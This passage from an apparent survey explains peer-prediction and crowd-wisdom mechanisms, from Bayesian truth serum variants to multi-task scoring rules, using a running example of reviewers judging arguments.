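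The running example also fails with three reviewers. When the payer compares a reviewer with one of her two peers, he sets that peer aside and calculates the shares and predictions from the other. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the finite formula adds one imaginary verdict of each kind, so the share of each verdict can only be one-third or two-thirds. If the remaining reviewer said "flawed", the share for "flawed" is 67% and the predicted share is 46%. If he said "sound", the share for "flawed" is 33% and the predicted share is 29%. The share for "flawed" is above its prediction in both cases, and the share for "sound" is below, so each reviewer earns more by saying "flawed" whatever she found. With these numbers, honest verdicts pay best only in groups of seven or more.

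Extreme predictions also cause trouble. Someone who predicts 0% for an answer that a peer then gives has a prediction score of minus infinity.

### A robust version for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes fixed the serum for yes-or-no questions. Their version asks for the same verdict and prediction, and works with any group of three or more. The payer scores a reviewer as follows.

1. He takes a peer's prediction of the share that will say "flawed".
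2. He moves it up if the reviewer said "flawed" and down by the same amount if she said "sound". The amount is the distance from the prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. He scores this shifted prediction with the quadratic rule against a third reviewer's verdict.
4. He scores the reviewer's own prediction in the same way and adds the two scores.

Suppose the peer also found a flaw and predicts 0.46. Our reviewer's verdict moves that prediction to 0.93 if she says "flawed" and to 0 if she says "sound". If she could see what the peer found, she would put the chance that a third reviewer says "flawed" at 0.52 if she had found a flaw herself and at 0.41 if she hadn't. If the peer found nothing and predicts 0.29, those chances are 0.41 and 0.24. In both cases, her belief is above the peer's prediction if she found a flaw and below it if she didn't.

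When her belief is above the peer's prediction, shifting that prediction up always brings it closer to her belief than shifting it down. The quadratic rule penalizes her only for the distance between the two, so she should report the flaw even if she doesn't know which peer she has drawn. The logarithmic rule lacks this property.

Each reviewer's total lies between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money and the payer can cap his budget. But the reviewers still need a common prior, and the payer can no longer tell from the scores who gave the true state the highest probability. Honesty is also no longer guaranteed to be the best-paid equilibrium. Witkowski and Parkes can leave out one reviewer at random and give her whatever remains of a fixed budget, which ensures that honesty pays at least as much as any other equilibrium.

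Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extended the method to questions with more than two answers. According to Cvitanić and colleagues, this extension requires that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than anyone else does. That condition is the intuition behind the serum, but Prelec's proof does not need to assume it.

### Asking before and after

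The payer can avoid assuming a common prior by asking each reviewer for a prediction before she sees the item. The two reviewers in the previous section started from different priors and both ended at 0.54. Beforehand, the one who found a flaw would have said 0.65 and the one who found nothing would have said 0.50. The first reviewer's estimate fell and the second's rose, so the payer can tell what each found.

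In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), Witkowski and Parkes built two mechanisms on this idea. In the basic one, a reviewer predicts a peer's verdict before and after reading. She never states her own verdict, which the payer infers from the direction of the change. The payer then scores both predictions against the peer's inferred verdict. Two reviewers are enough, and their priors can differ in any way, as long as each believes that finding a flaw makes it more likely that a peer found one.

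In the other mechanism, the reviewer gives a prediction beforehand and only a verdict afterwards. The payer adds a fixed amount δ to her prediction or subtracts it, depending on the verdict, then scores both the original and the shifted number with the quadratic rule. This gives her a reason to move her first prediction towards one half. For example, with δ = 0.2, someone who expects 65% does best by saying 62%. Since the best distortion depends only on her belief and δ, the payer can apply it for her, so she can report 65% truthfully. But he must know the smallest amount by which a reading can move beliefs, so that he can make δ small enough.

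Both mechanisms work only when there are two possible verdicts and the reviewer hasn't yet judged the item. An opinion poll can't use them, because people arrive with their opinions already formed. Witkowski and Parkes suggest that a system for reviewing papers could ask for the first prediction when the reviewer has seen only the title and abstract. But a specialist may recognise a familiar mistake in a philosophical argument from the abstract alone. Her first prediction would then contain part of her signal, and a disappointing paper might still turn out better than she expected. The direction in which she changed her prediction would show how the full text compared with her expectations, not whether she thinks the argument is sound.

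### Choice-matching

Cvitanić and colleagues kept the serum's two questions but simplified the payment. Under *choice-matching*, a reviewer receives

λ × her own prediction score + (1 − λ) × the average prediction score of the others who gave her verdict,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. She receives nothing if one of the available verdicts attracts none of the other reviewers, so a group that agrees to give one answer earns nothing.

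A reviewer's verdict now determines which group's forecasts count toward her score. If she has found a flaw, she thinks the best prediction for the share of "flawed" verdicts is 46%. Others who found a flaw will also predict 46%, while those who found nothing will predict 29%. She expects 46% to score better, so she reports the flaw.

Choice-matching is easier to explain than a ratio of logarithms. Experimenters who used the serum have often told people only that honesty was in their interest and that they didn't need to understand the formula. Cvitanić and colleagues note that nobody knows how many people believe such a claim. Choice-matching also works with small groups, since it needs only two more people than there are answers. In a large survey, most people can skip the prediction and rely on the predictions of those who gave the same answer.

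The incentive to be honest is weaker, though. With the logarithmic rule, hiding a flaw lowers the reviewer's expected score by 0.07 × (1 − λ) points, compared with 0.34 points under the serum. Even with λ close to zero, the payer would need to pay about five times as much per point to overcome the same temptation to lie.

Choice-matching assumes a common prior and, in its simplest form, that people who give the same answer make the same prediction. A weaker version of the second assumption is enough: their predictions need only be closer to one another than to those of people who answered differently. The method can still fail if one group forecasts better than the rest. Cvitanić and colleagues imagine a survey about occupations, where people might claim to be labour economists to share in the scores the economists' forecasts earn. If reviewers believed that those who find flaws forecast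 better, they would have a similar reason to report flaws they hadn't found.

Where predictions don't separate people well, another task may. For example, a company that wants honest ratings of a trial product can let each respondent pick a favourite from a list of existing products. It then gives her either her own pick or the pick of someone who rated the trial product as she did. She will want to be grouped with people who share her tastes, so she has a reason to rate honestly. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (2026) applies the method in a field survey about a public good.

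### Bayesian markets

Baillon replaced the prediction with a bet. In a *Bayesian market*, people trade an asset whose value is the share of the group that gives a certain answer, in our case "sound".

1. Each reviewer reports a verdict.
2. The payer draws a price at random between 0 and 1.
3. He offers the asset at that price to everyone who said "sound", and offers to buy it from everyone who said "flawed". They can accept or decline.
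4. He sells only if most of the potential sellers want to sell, and buys only if most of the potential buyers want to buy.
5. He counts the verdicts and settles the trades.

In a large honest group, a reviewer who found nothing expects the asset to be worth 0.71, and one who found a flaw expects 0.54. They both want to trade at any price between these values. At 0.60, for example, the first expects to gain 0.11 by buying, and the second expects to gain 0.06 by selling.

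The majority condition is there to prevent lying. Without it, a reviewer who found nothing could say "flawed" and hope to sell at a price of 0.90. The condition stops the payer from buying from her, because the honest buyers decline at that price. If everyone gives the same verdict, the market has either no buyers or no sellers, and nobody earns anything.

The reviewers trade with the payer because they couldn't profitably trade with one another. If a reviewer knew that a particular colleague wanted to sell, she would infer that he had found a flaw. He would likewise infer from her wish to buy that she had found a strength, and they would end up with the same estimate and no reason to trade.

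Bets are more familiar than scoring rules, but in the running example the stakes would have to be very large. Only 18% of prices lead to a trade, and someone who hasn't read the argument can still make money by saying "sound" and buying when the price is below 0.65. For reading to be worth $20, the asset would have to pay about $2,240 times the share saying "sound". An honest reader would earn only about $35 from the payer on average, but she would lose $336 if she bought at 0.60 and the argument was flawed. If the payer knows roughly where trades occur, he can reduce the stakes by drawing most prices from that range.

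Baillon's basic market assumes a common prior, though it tolerates some departures from it, and a variant works with as few as four people. The market handles only two answers, so it can't use Prelec's remedy of separating experts from non-experts. The reviewer with the subtle equivocation would expect the asset to be worth 0.90 and say "sound" to buy it.

Later papers developed several variants. *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) describes a method in which people bet on how an item's rating compares with that of a randomly chosen item. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) models people who first decide whether to make the effort to obtain a signal, as a reviewer decides whether to read the work under review. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) uses a mechanism based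 on Bayesian markets to reward and combine judgments about events whose outcome nobody will ever learn.

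## Recovering the right answer from honest reports

A payer who gets honest reports still has to turn them into a verdict on the argument. The obvious method, majority vote, can do worse than a single reader. If flawed arguments fool 60% of careful readers instead of 45%, a large group will vote "sound" every time and get the flawed half of the batch wrong, while a single careful reader would get only 37.5% of the batch wrong.

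Giving more weight to confident reviewers doesn't help here. Someone who has found a flaw is 73% sure that the argument is flawed, and someone who has found nothing is 59% sure that it is sound. When the argument is flawed, 40% of reviewers find the flaw and 60% don't, so the weighted vote for "sound" (0.60 × 0.59 = 0.35) still beats the weighted vote for "flawed" (0.40 × 0.73 = 0.29).

### More common than predicted

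*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more common than people predicted. The payer asks each person for a verdict and a prediction of others' verdicts, as in the Bayesian truth serum, which uses the same comparison in its information score to pay people.

| | If the argument is flawed | If the argument is sound |
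|---|---|---|
| Share saying "flawed" | 40% | 15% |
| Prediction by those who found a flaw | 33% | 33% |
| Prediction by those who found nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 28% | 27% |
| Majority verdict | "sound" | "sound" |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | "flawed" | "sound" |

The reviewers know that 40% of them will say "flawed" if the argument is flawed and 15% will if it is sound. They don't know which is the case, so each of them predicts a share in between. The actual share therefore exceeds the average prediction only if the argument is flawed. In effect, the rule lowers the share of "flawed" reports needed for a "flawed" verdict from 50% to about 27.5%.

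Prelec and colleagues prove that this works for any question with two possible answers if the group is very large, its members know how opinion would divide under each answer, and their signals are independent once we know the truth. With only nine reviewers, the rule would be right about 81% of the time in our example, compared with 63% for majority vote. With three, the figures are 70% and 65%.

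They also prove that no method can always find the answer from votes and confidence alone. For example, on each of two questions, two-thirds of people might say "yes" with 67% confidence and the rest "no" with 83% confidence. On the first question, people know that "yes" would get 95% of the vote if it were true and 67% if it were false, so the answer is "no". On the second, they know that "yes" would get 67% if true and 17% if false, so the answer is "yes". People's reports on the two questions differ only in their predictions of how others will vote.

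With three or more answers, several can be more common than predicted. Prelec and colleagues then multiply the share choosing each answer k by

Σᵢ (prediction for answer i by those who chose k) / (prediction for answer k by those who chose i),

and pick the answer with the highest result. This works if the people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. A payer may also want several arguments ranked from best to worst. Five arguments can be ranked in 120 ways, too many for a reviewer to predict the share of each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore asks people to predict only the group's top choice or its overall ranking.

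### State capitals and paintings

The best-known test question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) reports that 67% of people said yes, but the group had predicted that 77% would, so the rule correctly picks "no". For Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes and the group had predicted 59%, so the rule picks "yes", as the majority did.

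Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items where they also asked about confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The gains varied by subject. Three groups of students and other university members judged whether each state's largest city was its capital, and the rule cut the majority's errors by 48%. On 80 trivia questions, it cut them by only 14%, even though the researchers had chosen questions so that the majority in a pilot got about half wrong. Most of the average predictions were between 40% and 60%, which left the rule few chances to overrule the majority.

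In the test on art, 20 professionals estimated the prices of 90 works, and majority vote tended to undervalue the expensive ones. For a work worth $100,000, an individual professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The rule removed the bias by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price to about 25%. A majority vote among reviewers could be biased towards "sound" in the same way if they all know that most arguments in a batch are sound.

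### Smaller gains and failures

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to future events. They tested participants' knowledge of the subject so they could analyse the best-informed separately.

| Predictions | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
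| 216 football games, top scorers on the quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races, top scorers on the quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did best among people who had shown they knew the subject, but its lead was only two or three football games and three or four election races. Among people who merely called themselves experts on politics, it did worse than majority vote. Rutchick and colleagues also cite an earlier study of football predictions in which majority vote beat the rule among self-described experts.

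Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, asked 199 people in Singapore to judge the prices of 20 digital artworks sold as NFTs. When the researchers sorted the prices into high and low, the rule was right for 10 of the 20 artworks, no better than a coin toss. For 16 artworks, the difference between the average belief and the average prediction was not statistically significant. The researchers' own method was right for 12, which was not significantly better across all 20.

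Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, for groups of language models, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under the rule than under majority vote. They suggest that capable models have fewer shared biases for the rule to correct. However, they shuffle the answer labels before estimating what each model's answer predicts about the others'. In our example, shuffling would hide the reviewers' tendency to err towards "sound", the bias the rule needs to correct. Their proof therefore doesn't show that majority vote is safe when several models tend to miss the same flaws.

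### A new kind of flaw

The rule depends on reviewers' predictions being roughly right. If reviewers who find a flaw think it is obvious, and predict that more than 62% of the others will report it, the average prediction rises above 40% and the rule selects "sound". Reviewers who find the flaw must realise that many others will miss it, though they needn't know exactly how many.

The rule can still give the right answer when people make some other mistakes. Prelec and colleagues consider people who predict only the split they think more likely. In our example, reviewers would predict 40% if they had found a flaw and 15% if they hadn't. The average would be 25%, so the rule would still pick "flawed". Others may find the task too hard and answer 50%, which makes the rule more like majority vote. About half the reviewers could do this without changing the verdict.

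A new kind of flaw is a bigger problem. Suppose 80% of careful readers miss it. If everyone knew this, they would predict between 15% and 20% "flawed" reports, and the rule would correctly pick "flawed". But the reviewers assume the flaws are the usual kind, so they still predict 25% or 33%, for an average of 27%. Only 20% report "flawed", which is less than predicted, so the rule wrongly picks "sound".

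Those who found the flaw can't fix this by making better predictions. Even if they all realised that the flaw was new and predicted that nobody else would see it, the average prediction would still be slightly above 20%. The reviewers who missed it would have to lower their predictions, but they don't know that the flaw exists.

The rule can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose a sound argument has such a strange conclusion that 35% of readers wrongly object to it. If readers expected the usual number of objections and predicted 28% on average, the rule would classify the argument as flawed, because objections were more common than predicted.

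Chen and colleagues' method could at least warn the payer. In the version for simple verdicts, he also asks some reviewers how likely they think it is that the argument is flawed. Those who found a flaw say 73% and predict that 33% of reports will say "flawed". Those who found nothing say 41% and predict 25%. Extending a straight line through these two points shows that someone certain of a flaw would predict 40%, and someone certain that the argument is sound would predict 15%. The payer picks the verdict whose figure is closer to the actual share of "flawed" reports. With the new flaw, that share is 20%, so he would still choose "sound". But in a large group, 20% is too far from both figures to be chance, so he would know that the reviewers had misjudged this type of argument. An error that reviewers all picked up from the same AI assistant could mislead both methods.

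Reviewers may also try to influence the verdict. Someone who wants an argument rejected can predict very few "flawed" reports, which makes the actual number look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by using the Bayesian truth serum to decide how much to pay each person. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) develops a mechanism for voters who care which option wins.

### Markets that settle themselves

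In a prediction market, people trade on what will happen, and the price serves as the group's forecast. The event normally settles the bets, but if no event can settle them, the payer might use the market's final price instead. Lehmann compares such a market to a bubble, because the asset has no value apart from what other traders will pay. He describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which researchers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. Its forecasts were 75% correct, but the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets.

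*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a market design for questions whose answers nobody can check. The market works as follows when applied to an argument.

1. Reviewers arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts, reads the argument and announces a probability that it is flawed.
2. After each forecast, the payer ends the market with a small fixed probability.
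3. He uses the final forecast, r, in place of the truth. A reviewer who changed the forecast from p to q receives r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
4. The last k reviewers receive a flat fee instead.

Suppose the market starts with a forecast of 0.50 for "flawed". The first reviewer finds a flaw and raises the forecast to 0.73, and the second finds nothing and lowers it to 0.65. If four of the first ten reviewers find the flaw, the forecast reaches 0.86. "Flawed" is then the more likely answer even though most reviewers found nothing, because they all know that finding a flaw is stronger evidence than not finding one. If the market closes at 0.86, the first reviewer earns 0.24 points and the second loses 0.06.

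The flat fee is there because reviewers can mislead those who come after them. Suppose the second forecast settled the first reviewer's payment. If she found nothing, she would expect 0.015 points for saying so and 0.090 for pretending to have found a flaw, because the second reviewer would believe her and a confident forecast scores well when the next one agrees with it. As more people read the argument independently, her influence on the final forecast fades. In this example, the first reviewer does best by reporting honestly if at least six others follow her. Srinivasan and colleagues give a general formula that guarantees honesty after any sequence of forecasts, but it requires about 90.

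The last reviewers therefore matter most, yet their pay doesn't depend on what they say. Random stopping is supposed to keep them careful, since no reviewer knows whether she is near the end. If a market averages 26 reviewers and the last six get the flat fee, each has a 79% chance of being scored. But the proof assumes that every reviewer has useful information and doesn't include the cost of getting it. If the final forecast were as good as an answer key, reading would add 0.040 points on average to the first reviewer's score, but only 0.018 to the score of a reviewer who arrived when the forecast was already 0.86. To cover $20 worth of reading, the payer would have to offer about $500 per point for the first reviewer and $1,100 for the later one. A late reviewer who skips the reading can repeat the forecast she sees.

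The payer could instead put k trusted reviewers at the end, if he has that many for each argument. Srinivasan and colleagues leave modeling effort and running experiments with real participants to future work.

The market also needs a common prior, so it also fails on the new kind of flaw. Suppose 50 reviewers read the argument and ten find the flaw, but all 50 still believe that 40% of careful readers would find it. The forecast would end below 2%, and the reviewers who found the flaw would generally lose points for reporting it.

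## Scoring reviewers across many items

A payer needs to know how often reviewers would say "flawed" anyway to decide how much to pay for that verdict. In the original peer prediction method he calculates this from a prior, and in the Bayesian truth serum he collects reviewers' predictions. If he has a batch of similar arguments, he can instead count how often a peer says "flawed" about the other arguments. Computer scientists call such schemes *multi-task mechanisms*. Reviewers report only their verdicts, and they can start from different priors as long as they all regard the arguments as alike before reading them.

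### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the first such mechanism in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). They had in mind paid image labelling and online courses where students grade one another. The mechanism works as follows when there are two reviewers and two possible verdicts.

1. The payer gives both reviewers one argument in common, and gives each of them at least one other argument.
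2. They report a verdict on everything, without knowing which argument will count as the shared one.
3. Each earns a point if their verdicts on the shared argument match.
4. Each loses a point if her verdict on a second argument matches his verdict on a third.

In the running example, two careful and honest readers agree on a shared argument with probability

0.5 × (0.85² + 0.15²) + 0.5 × (0.45² + 0.55²) = 0.625.

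Two honest reviewers agree by chance on unrelated arguments with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, so each earns 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08 points on average. A reviewer who always says "sound" matches an honest peer 65% of the time on both shared and unrelated arguments, so she earns nothing on average. If both reviewers always say "sound", they gain a point for matching on the shared argument and lose it for matching on the unrelated ones.

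The subtraction also removes the incentive to hide a flaw. A reviewer who has found one expects her peer to say "flawed" with probability 0.46, compared with 0.35 for an argument picked at random. She therefore expects to gain about 0.11 points by reporting the flaw and to lose 0.11 by saying "sound". The peer truth serum divides by a similar baseline, but it requires the payer to publish that baseline in advance.

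The 0.08 comes from a simple formula. Let a be the share of sound arguments that readers call "sound", b the share of flawed arguments that they call "sound", and D = a − b the gap between them. When half the arguments are sound, two readers both say "sound" about the same argument more often than about unrelated ones by

(a² + b²)/2 − ((a + b)/2)² = (a − b)²/4 = D²/4.

The excess for "flawed" is the same, because 1 − a and 1 − b also differ by D. The average score is therefore D²/2. Here D is 0.40, which gives 0.08.

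If the two reviewers differ in skill, D² becomes D₁ × D₂, her gap times his. Suppose she says "sound" with probability f when she has found nothing and with probability g when she has found a flaw. Her gap then becomes (f − g) × D₁. Honest reporting makes this as large as possible, because it sets f to 1 and g to 0. If she ignores what she found, f equals g and she earns nothing.

To make up for $20 of reading, the payer must offer $250 per point. On a single argument, an honest reviewer then wins $250 about 28% of the time, loses $250 about 20% of the time, and otherwise receives nothing. Because the score depends on the square of D, the rate rises quickly as flawed arguments fool more readers. It would be $640 if they fooled 60% of readers, which makes D 0.25, and $16,000 if they fooled 80%.

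In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a reviewer who makes no effort is no more accurate than a coin toss, and one who makes an effort reaches her own level of accuracy, which the payer doesn't need to know. They prove that full effort and honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. It is essentially the only equilibrium if each item in the batch has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted reviewer who is honest and more accurate than a coin toss, even if the payer doesn't know who the trusted reviewers are.

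### Four grades of truthfulness

Paying the same fee for every report is "truthful" in the weakest sense, because nobody gains by lying. Theorists have therefore defined stronger guarantees.

| Grade | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Truthful | Honesty is a reviewer's best choice, or tied for best, if everyone else is honest |
| Informed-truthful | No combination of strategies pays more than honesty by everyone, and any in which a reviewer ignores the items pays strictly less |
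| Strongly truthful | Honesty by everyone pays strictly more than any other combination, unless all reviewers relabel their answers in the same way |
| Dominantly truthful | Honesty maximizes a reviewer's expected payment whatever the others do, and strictly beats everything except relabelling if she expects an informative peer to be honest |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism is strongly truthful when there are two possible verdicts and careful readers tend to agree, but it is not dominantly truthful. If a reviewer's peer reports the opposite of what he finds, his gap is negative, and she loses 0.08 points on average by reporting honestly. She would do better to reverse her verdicts too.

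Dominant truthfulness does not imply informed truthfulness. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) distinguishes them because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, honesty can be each person's best choice even though some other combination of choices would pay everyone more. Informed truthfulness is more useful to a payer worried about lazy reviewers, because it ensures that reviewers earn less if they all skip the reading than if they all do it.

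### More than two verdicts

Suppose reviewers can choose between "sound", "minor flaw" and "fatal flaw". The table shows how much more often each pair of verdicts occurs when two reviewers judge the same argument than when they judge unrelated ones. The figures are invented but possible.

| | Peer says "sound" | Peer says "minor flaw" | Peer says "fatal flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "sound" | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
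| Reviewer says "minor flaw" | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Reviewer says "fatal flaw" | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

If only exact matches count, honest reviewers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.16 points. But when one reviewer finds a minor flaw, the other finds a fatal flaw more often than by chance, since both usually mean that something is wrong with the argument. Two reviewers who call every flaw fatal turn these disagreements into matches and earn 0.20 points.

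Victor Shnayder and colleagues solved this problem in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* with the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, which counts two verdicts as a match whenever their cell in the table is positive. Honest reviewers now earn 0.20 as well. No other strategy can earn more, because honest reviewers already collect every positive cell and none of the negative ones. Since each row adds up to zero, a reviewer who gives the same verdict every time earns nothing. The mechanism is therefore informed-truthful for every table, and the payer needs to know only the signs of its cells.

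The mechanism is not always strongly truthful. The rows for "minor flaw" and "fatal flaw" have the same signs, so a reviewer loses nothing by calling a minor flaw fatal. The payer rewards her for finding flaws but not for judging how serious they are. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no mechanism in this family can do better using the signs alone. For some tables, no mechanism in the family is strongly truthful even if the payer knows the exact figures.

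They measured how common the problem is in 325,523 assessments that students made of one another's work, covering 104 questions in 17 online courses. Exact matching would have been strongly truthful for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five. Neighbouring grades tended to occur together. Correlated Agreement would have separated all the grades in roughly half of the questions. These figures assume that the students' reports roughly matched what they thought.

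A payer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. He divides the items into two halves and uses the signs from each half to score the other, so that no report on an item affects the rule for scoring that item. Reviewers could still try to distort the estimates, but they would gain little, because even if they could choose the signs themselves, they would earn the most from the true signs and honest reports. The guarantee is only approximate, and the number of items it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible verdicts.

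### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck put these mechanisms into a common framework, in which the payer rewards each reviewer for the mutual information between her reports and a peer's. Their argument, like their proof for the Bayesian truth serum, relies on the *data-processing inequality*, the principle that processing a signal can't add information to it. A reviewer who distorts her signal can therefore only reduce the information that her reports share with her peer's, or leave it unchanged. This is true whatever the peer does with his own signal, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

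Many measures in information theory have this property. One of them, the total variation distance, is the sum of the positive cells in a table like the one above, which is also what honest reviewers earn on average under Correlated Agreement. The best-known measure, which uses logarithms, is hard to pay out fairly because the payer sees only a sample of verdicts. In the running example, two careful readers share 0.015 points of information, but two people guessing at random on a batch of 33 arguments would appear to share about the same amount. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore assume a very large number of items.

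Kong found a measure that works with a small, fixed number of items. When there are two possible verdicts, the payer makes a table of how often each pair of verdicts occurs and takes its *determinant*, which is the product of the two cells where the reviewers agree minus the product of the two cells where they disagree. He does this separately for each half of the batch and multiplies the two determinants. Here is a possible outcome for eight arguments.

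| | First four arguments | Last four arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "sound" | 2 | 1 |
| Both say "flawed" | 1 | 2 |
| Only she says "sound" | 1 | 0 |
| Only he says "sound" | 0 | 1 |
| Determinant | 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2 | 1 × 2 − 0 × 1 = 2 |

She earns 2 × 2 = 4 points. If she had said "sound" every time, each determinant would have been zero. If she had reversed all her verdicts, each would have been −2, and she would still have earned 4.

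Each half of the items gives an independent, unbiased estimate of the true determinant, up to a known factor, so multiplying the two estimates makes the average payment proportional to the determinant's square. The mechanism is dominantly truthful and informed-truthful, and the payer needs no prior knowledge, not even whether the two reviewers tend to agree. The payer needs at least 2C items for C possible verdicts, or four items if the verdicts are "sound" and "flawed".

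The theorem holds with four items, but a batch that small does not produce sensible payments. In the running example, the true determinant is D²/4, or 0.04, and an honest reviewer earns an average of 0.0064 points for a batch of four. For that average to cover $80 of reading, the payer must offer $12,500 per point. The reviewer would then win $12,500 in 2.8% of cases, lose $12,500 in 2.1%, and get nothing in the rest. Even with 100 arguments, the standard deviation of her payment would be about 1.4 times the average. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, it would be about 0.6 times the average if the payer used all the unrelated pairs instead of drawing one at random.

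### How few items are enough

Later work has established that the minimum of 2C items applies beyond Kong's construction. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) looked for payment rules that average zero when two people's reports are unrelated and that never reward distorting a signal, whatever the pattern of agreement. With three items or fewer, the only such rule pays nothing on average. With four or five items and two verdicts, the only one is the squared determinant, apart from changes of scale. With six items, they found others. They also reduced the variance of Kong's payment by averaging it over every way of dividing the batch. A payer who lets the number of items vary at random can use a different measure, which is based on the quadratic scoring rule and needs fewer than three items on average.

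Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism can work with three items because it assumes careful readers tend to agree. That assumption seems safe for most batches of arguments, but it might not be if the payer paired a reviewer with someone from a rival school who rejects whatever she accepts. The determinant mechanism would reward even that pair, since consistent disagreement is also informative.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends these limits to longer lists of verdicts. When two reviewers each choose from n possible verdicts, a rule of this type needs at least 2n items. If one reviewer grades from one to five and the other says only "sound" or "flawed", every rule of this type that uses a fixed number of items gives the first reviewer zero on average.

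The same paper also shows that when both reviewers choose from the same number of possible verdicts, every such rule pays zero on average whenever the determinant is zero, which can happen even when their reports are strongly related. Suppose the payer adds a third option, "unsure", to a batch in which every argument is either sound or flawed. If reviewers' verdicts depend only on which kind of argument they are reading, plus independent errors, the determinant of the three-by-three table is always zero. Honest reviewers would earn the same on average as reviewers who didn't read the arguments. Correlated Agreement doesn't have this problem, but the payer has to know the signs or learn them from a large batch.

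### A peer as a noisy answer key

Yang Liu and Yiling Chen found another use for a large batch. Under their *surrogate scoring rules*, the payer treats a peer's verdict as an answer key with known error rates, an idea that Kong traces to research on machine learning from noisy data. Let S(sound) and S(flawed) be the scores that a reviewer's forecast would receive if the argument turned out to be sound or flawed. In the running example, a peer calls 15% of sound arguments "flawed" and 45% of flawed arguments "sound". The payer gives the reviewer

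(0.55 × S(sound) − 0.15 × S(flawed)) / 0.40 if the peer says "sound", and

(0.85 × S(flawed) − 0.45 × S(sound)) / 0.40 if the peer says "flawed".

The 0.40 is D again. If the argument is sound, the peer says so 85% of the time, the S(flawed) terms cancel, and the average is exactly S(sound). If the argument is flawed, the average is S(flawed). The reviewer can therefore expect to earn what she would have earned with a real answer key, and $217 per point is again enough to cover $20 of reading. But her actual payments vary more. Suppose she finds no flaw and announces a 0.65 chance that the argument is sound. With an answer key, she would score −0.42 if the argument is sound and −1.06 if it is flawed. Here she scores −0.19 if the peer says it is sound and −1.78 if the peer says it is flawed.

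The payer can estimate the error rates if at least three people read each argument. In the example, 65% of verdicts are "sound", both readers say "sound" in 46% of pairs, and all three do in 35% of trios. Those three figures determine the share of sound arguments and both error rates, as long as readers are more likely to call a sound argument "sound" than a flawed one and make their mistakes independently.

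It is a strong assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose two reviewers had the same teacher and always reach the same verdict, though each is still fooled by 45% of flawed arguments. The payer would conclude that they never make mistakes. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme they would earn 1 − 0.545 = 0.455 points per argument, nearly six times as much as independent readers who are just as accurate. Honesty would still be their best strategy, because that result doesn't depend on independent mistakes, but the payer could no longer judge their accuracy from their payments. Similarly, with at least three informative reviewers, average payments under Kong's mechanism rank reviewers by how informative their verdicts are about the truth, but only if their errors are independent.

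### Arguments that are not alike

All these schemes assume that the items look alike before anyone reads them. A batch that mixes subjects can break this assumption. Suppose half the arguments are about logic, where 80% are sound, and half are about theology, where 20% are. Everything else is as before, so reviewers still say "flawed" 35% of the time overall.

A reviewer who finds a flaw in a logic argument still thinks the argument is slightly more likely than not to be sound. She gives her peer a 34% chance of saying "flawed", which is below the 35% baseline, so she expects to lose about 0.01 points by reporting the flaw and to gain as much by hiding it. The payer can fix this by comparing logic arguments only with other logic arguments. The baseline for "flawed" then falls to 23%, and she can again expect to gain 0.11 points by reporting the flaw. But the payer has to notice every difference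 that reviewers can see in advance, including an author's reputation. Reviewers can also use such features to match each other's reports without reading any further, which is the problem of cheap signals.

### Reviewers who see the whole batch

Kong also assumes that each reviewer applies the same rule to every item. But a referee with five papers might hesitate to reject all of them, so her verdict on the last one would depend on the other four. Varying the rule this way makes no difference in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme or Correlated Agreement if the payer shuffles the items separately for each reviewer. Shnayder and colleagues show that a reviewer who changes rules from item to item then earns the same on average as one who uses a blend of those rules throughout.

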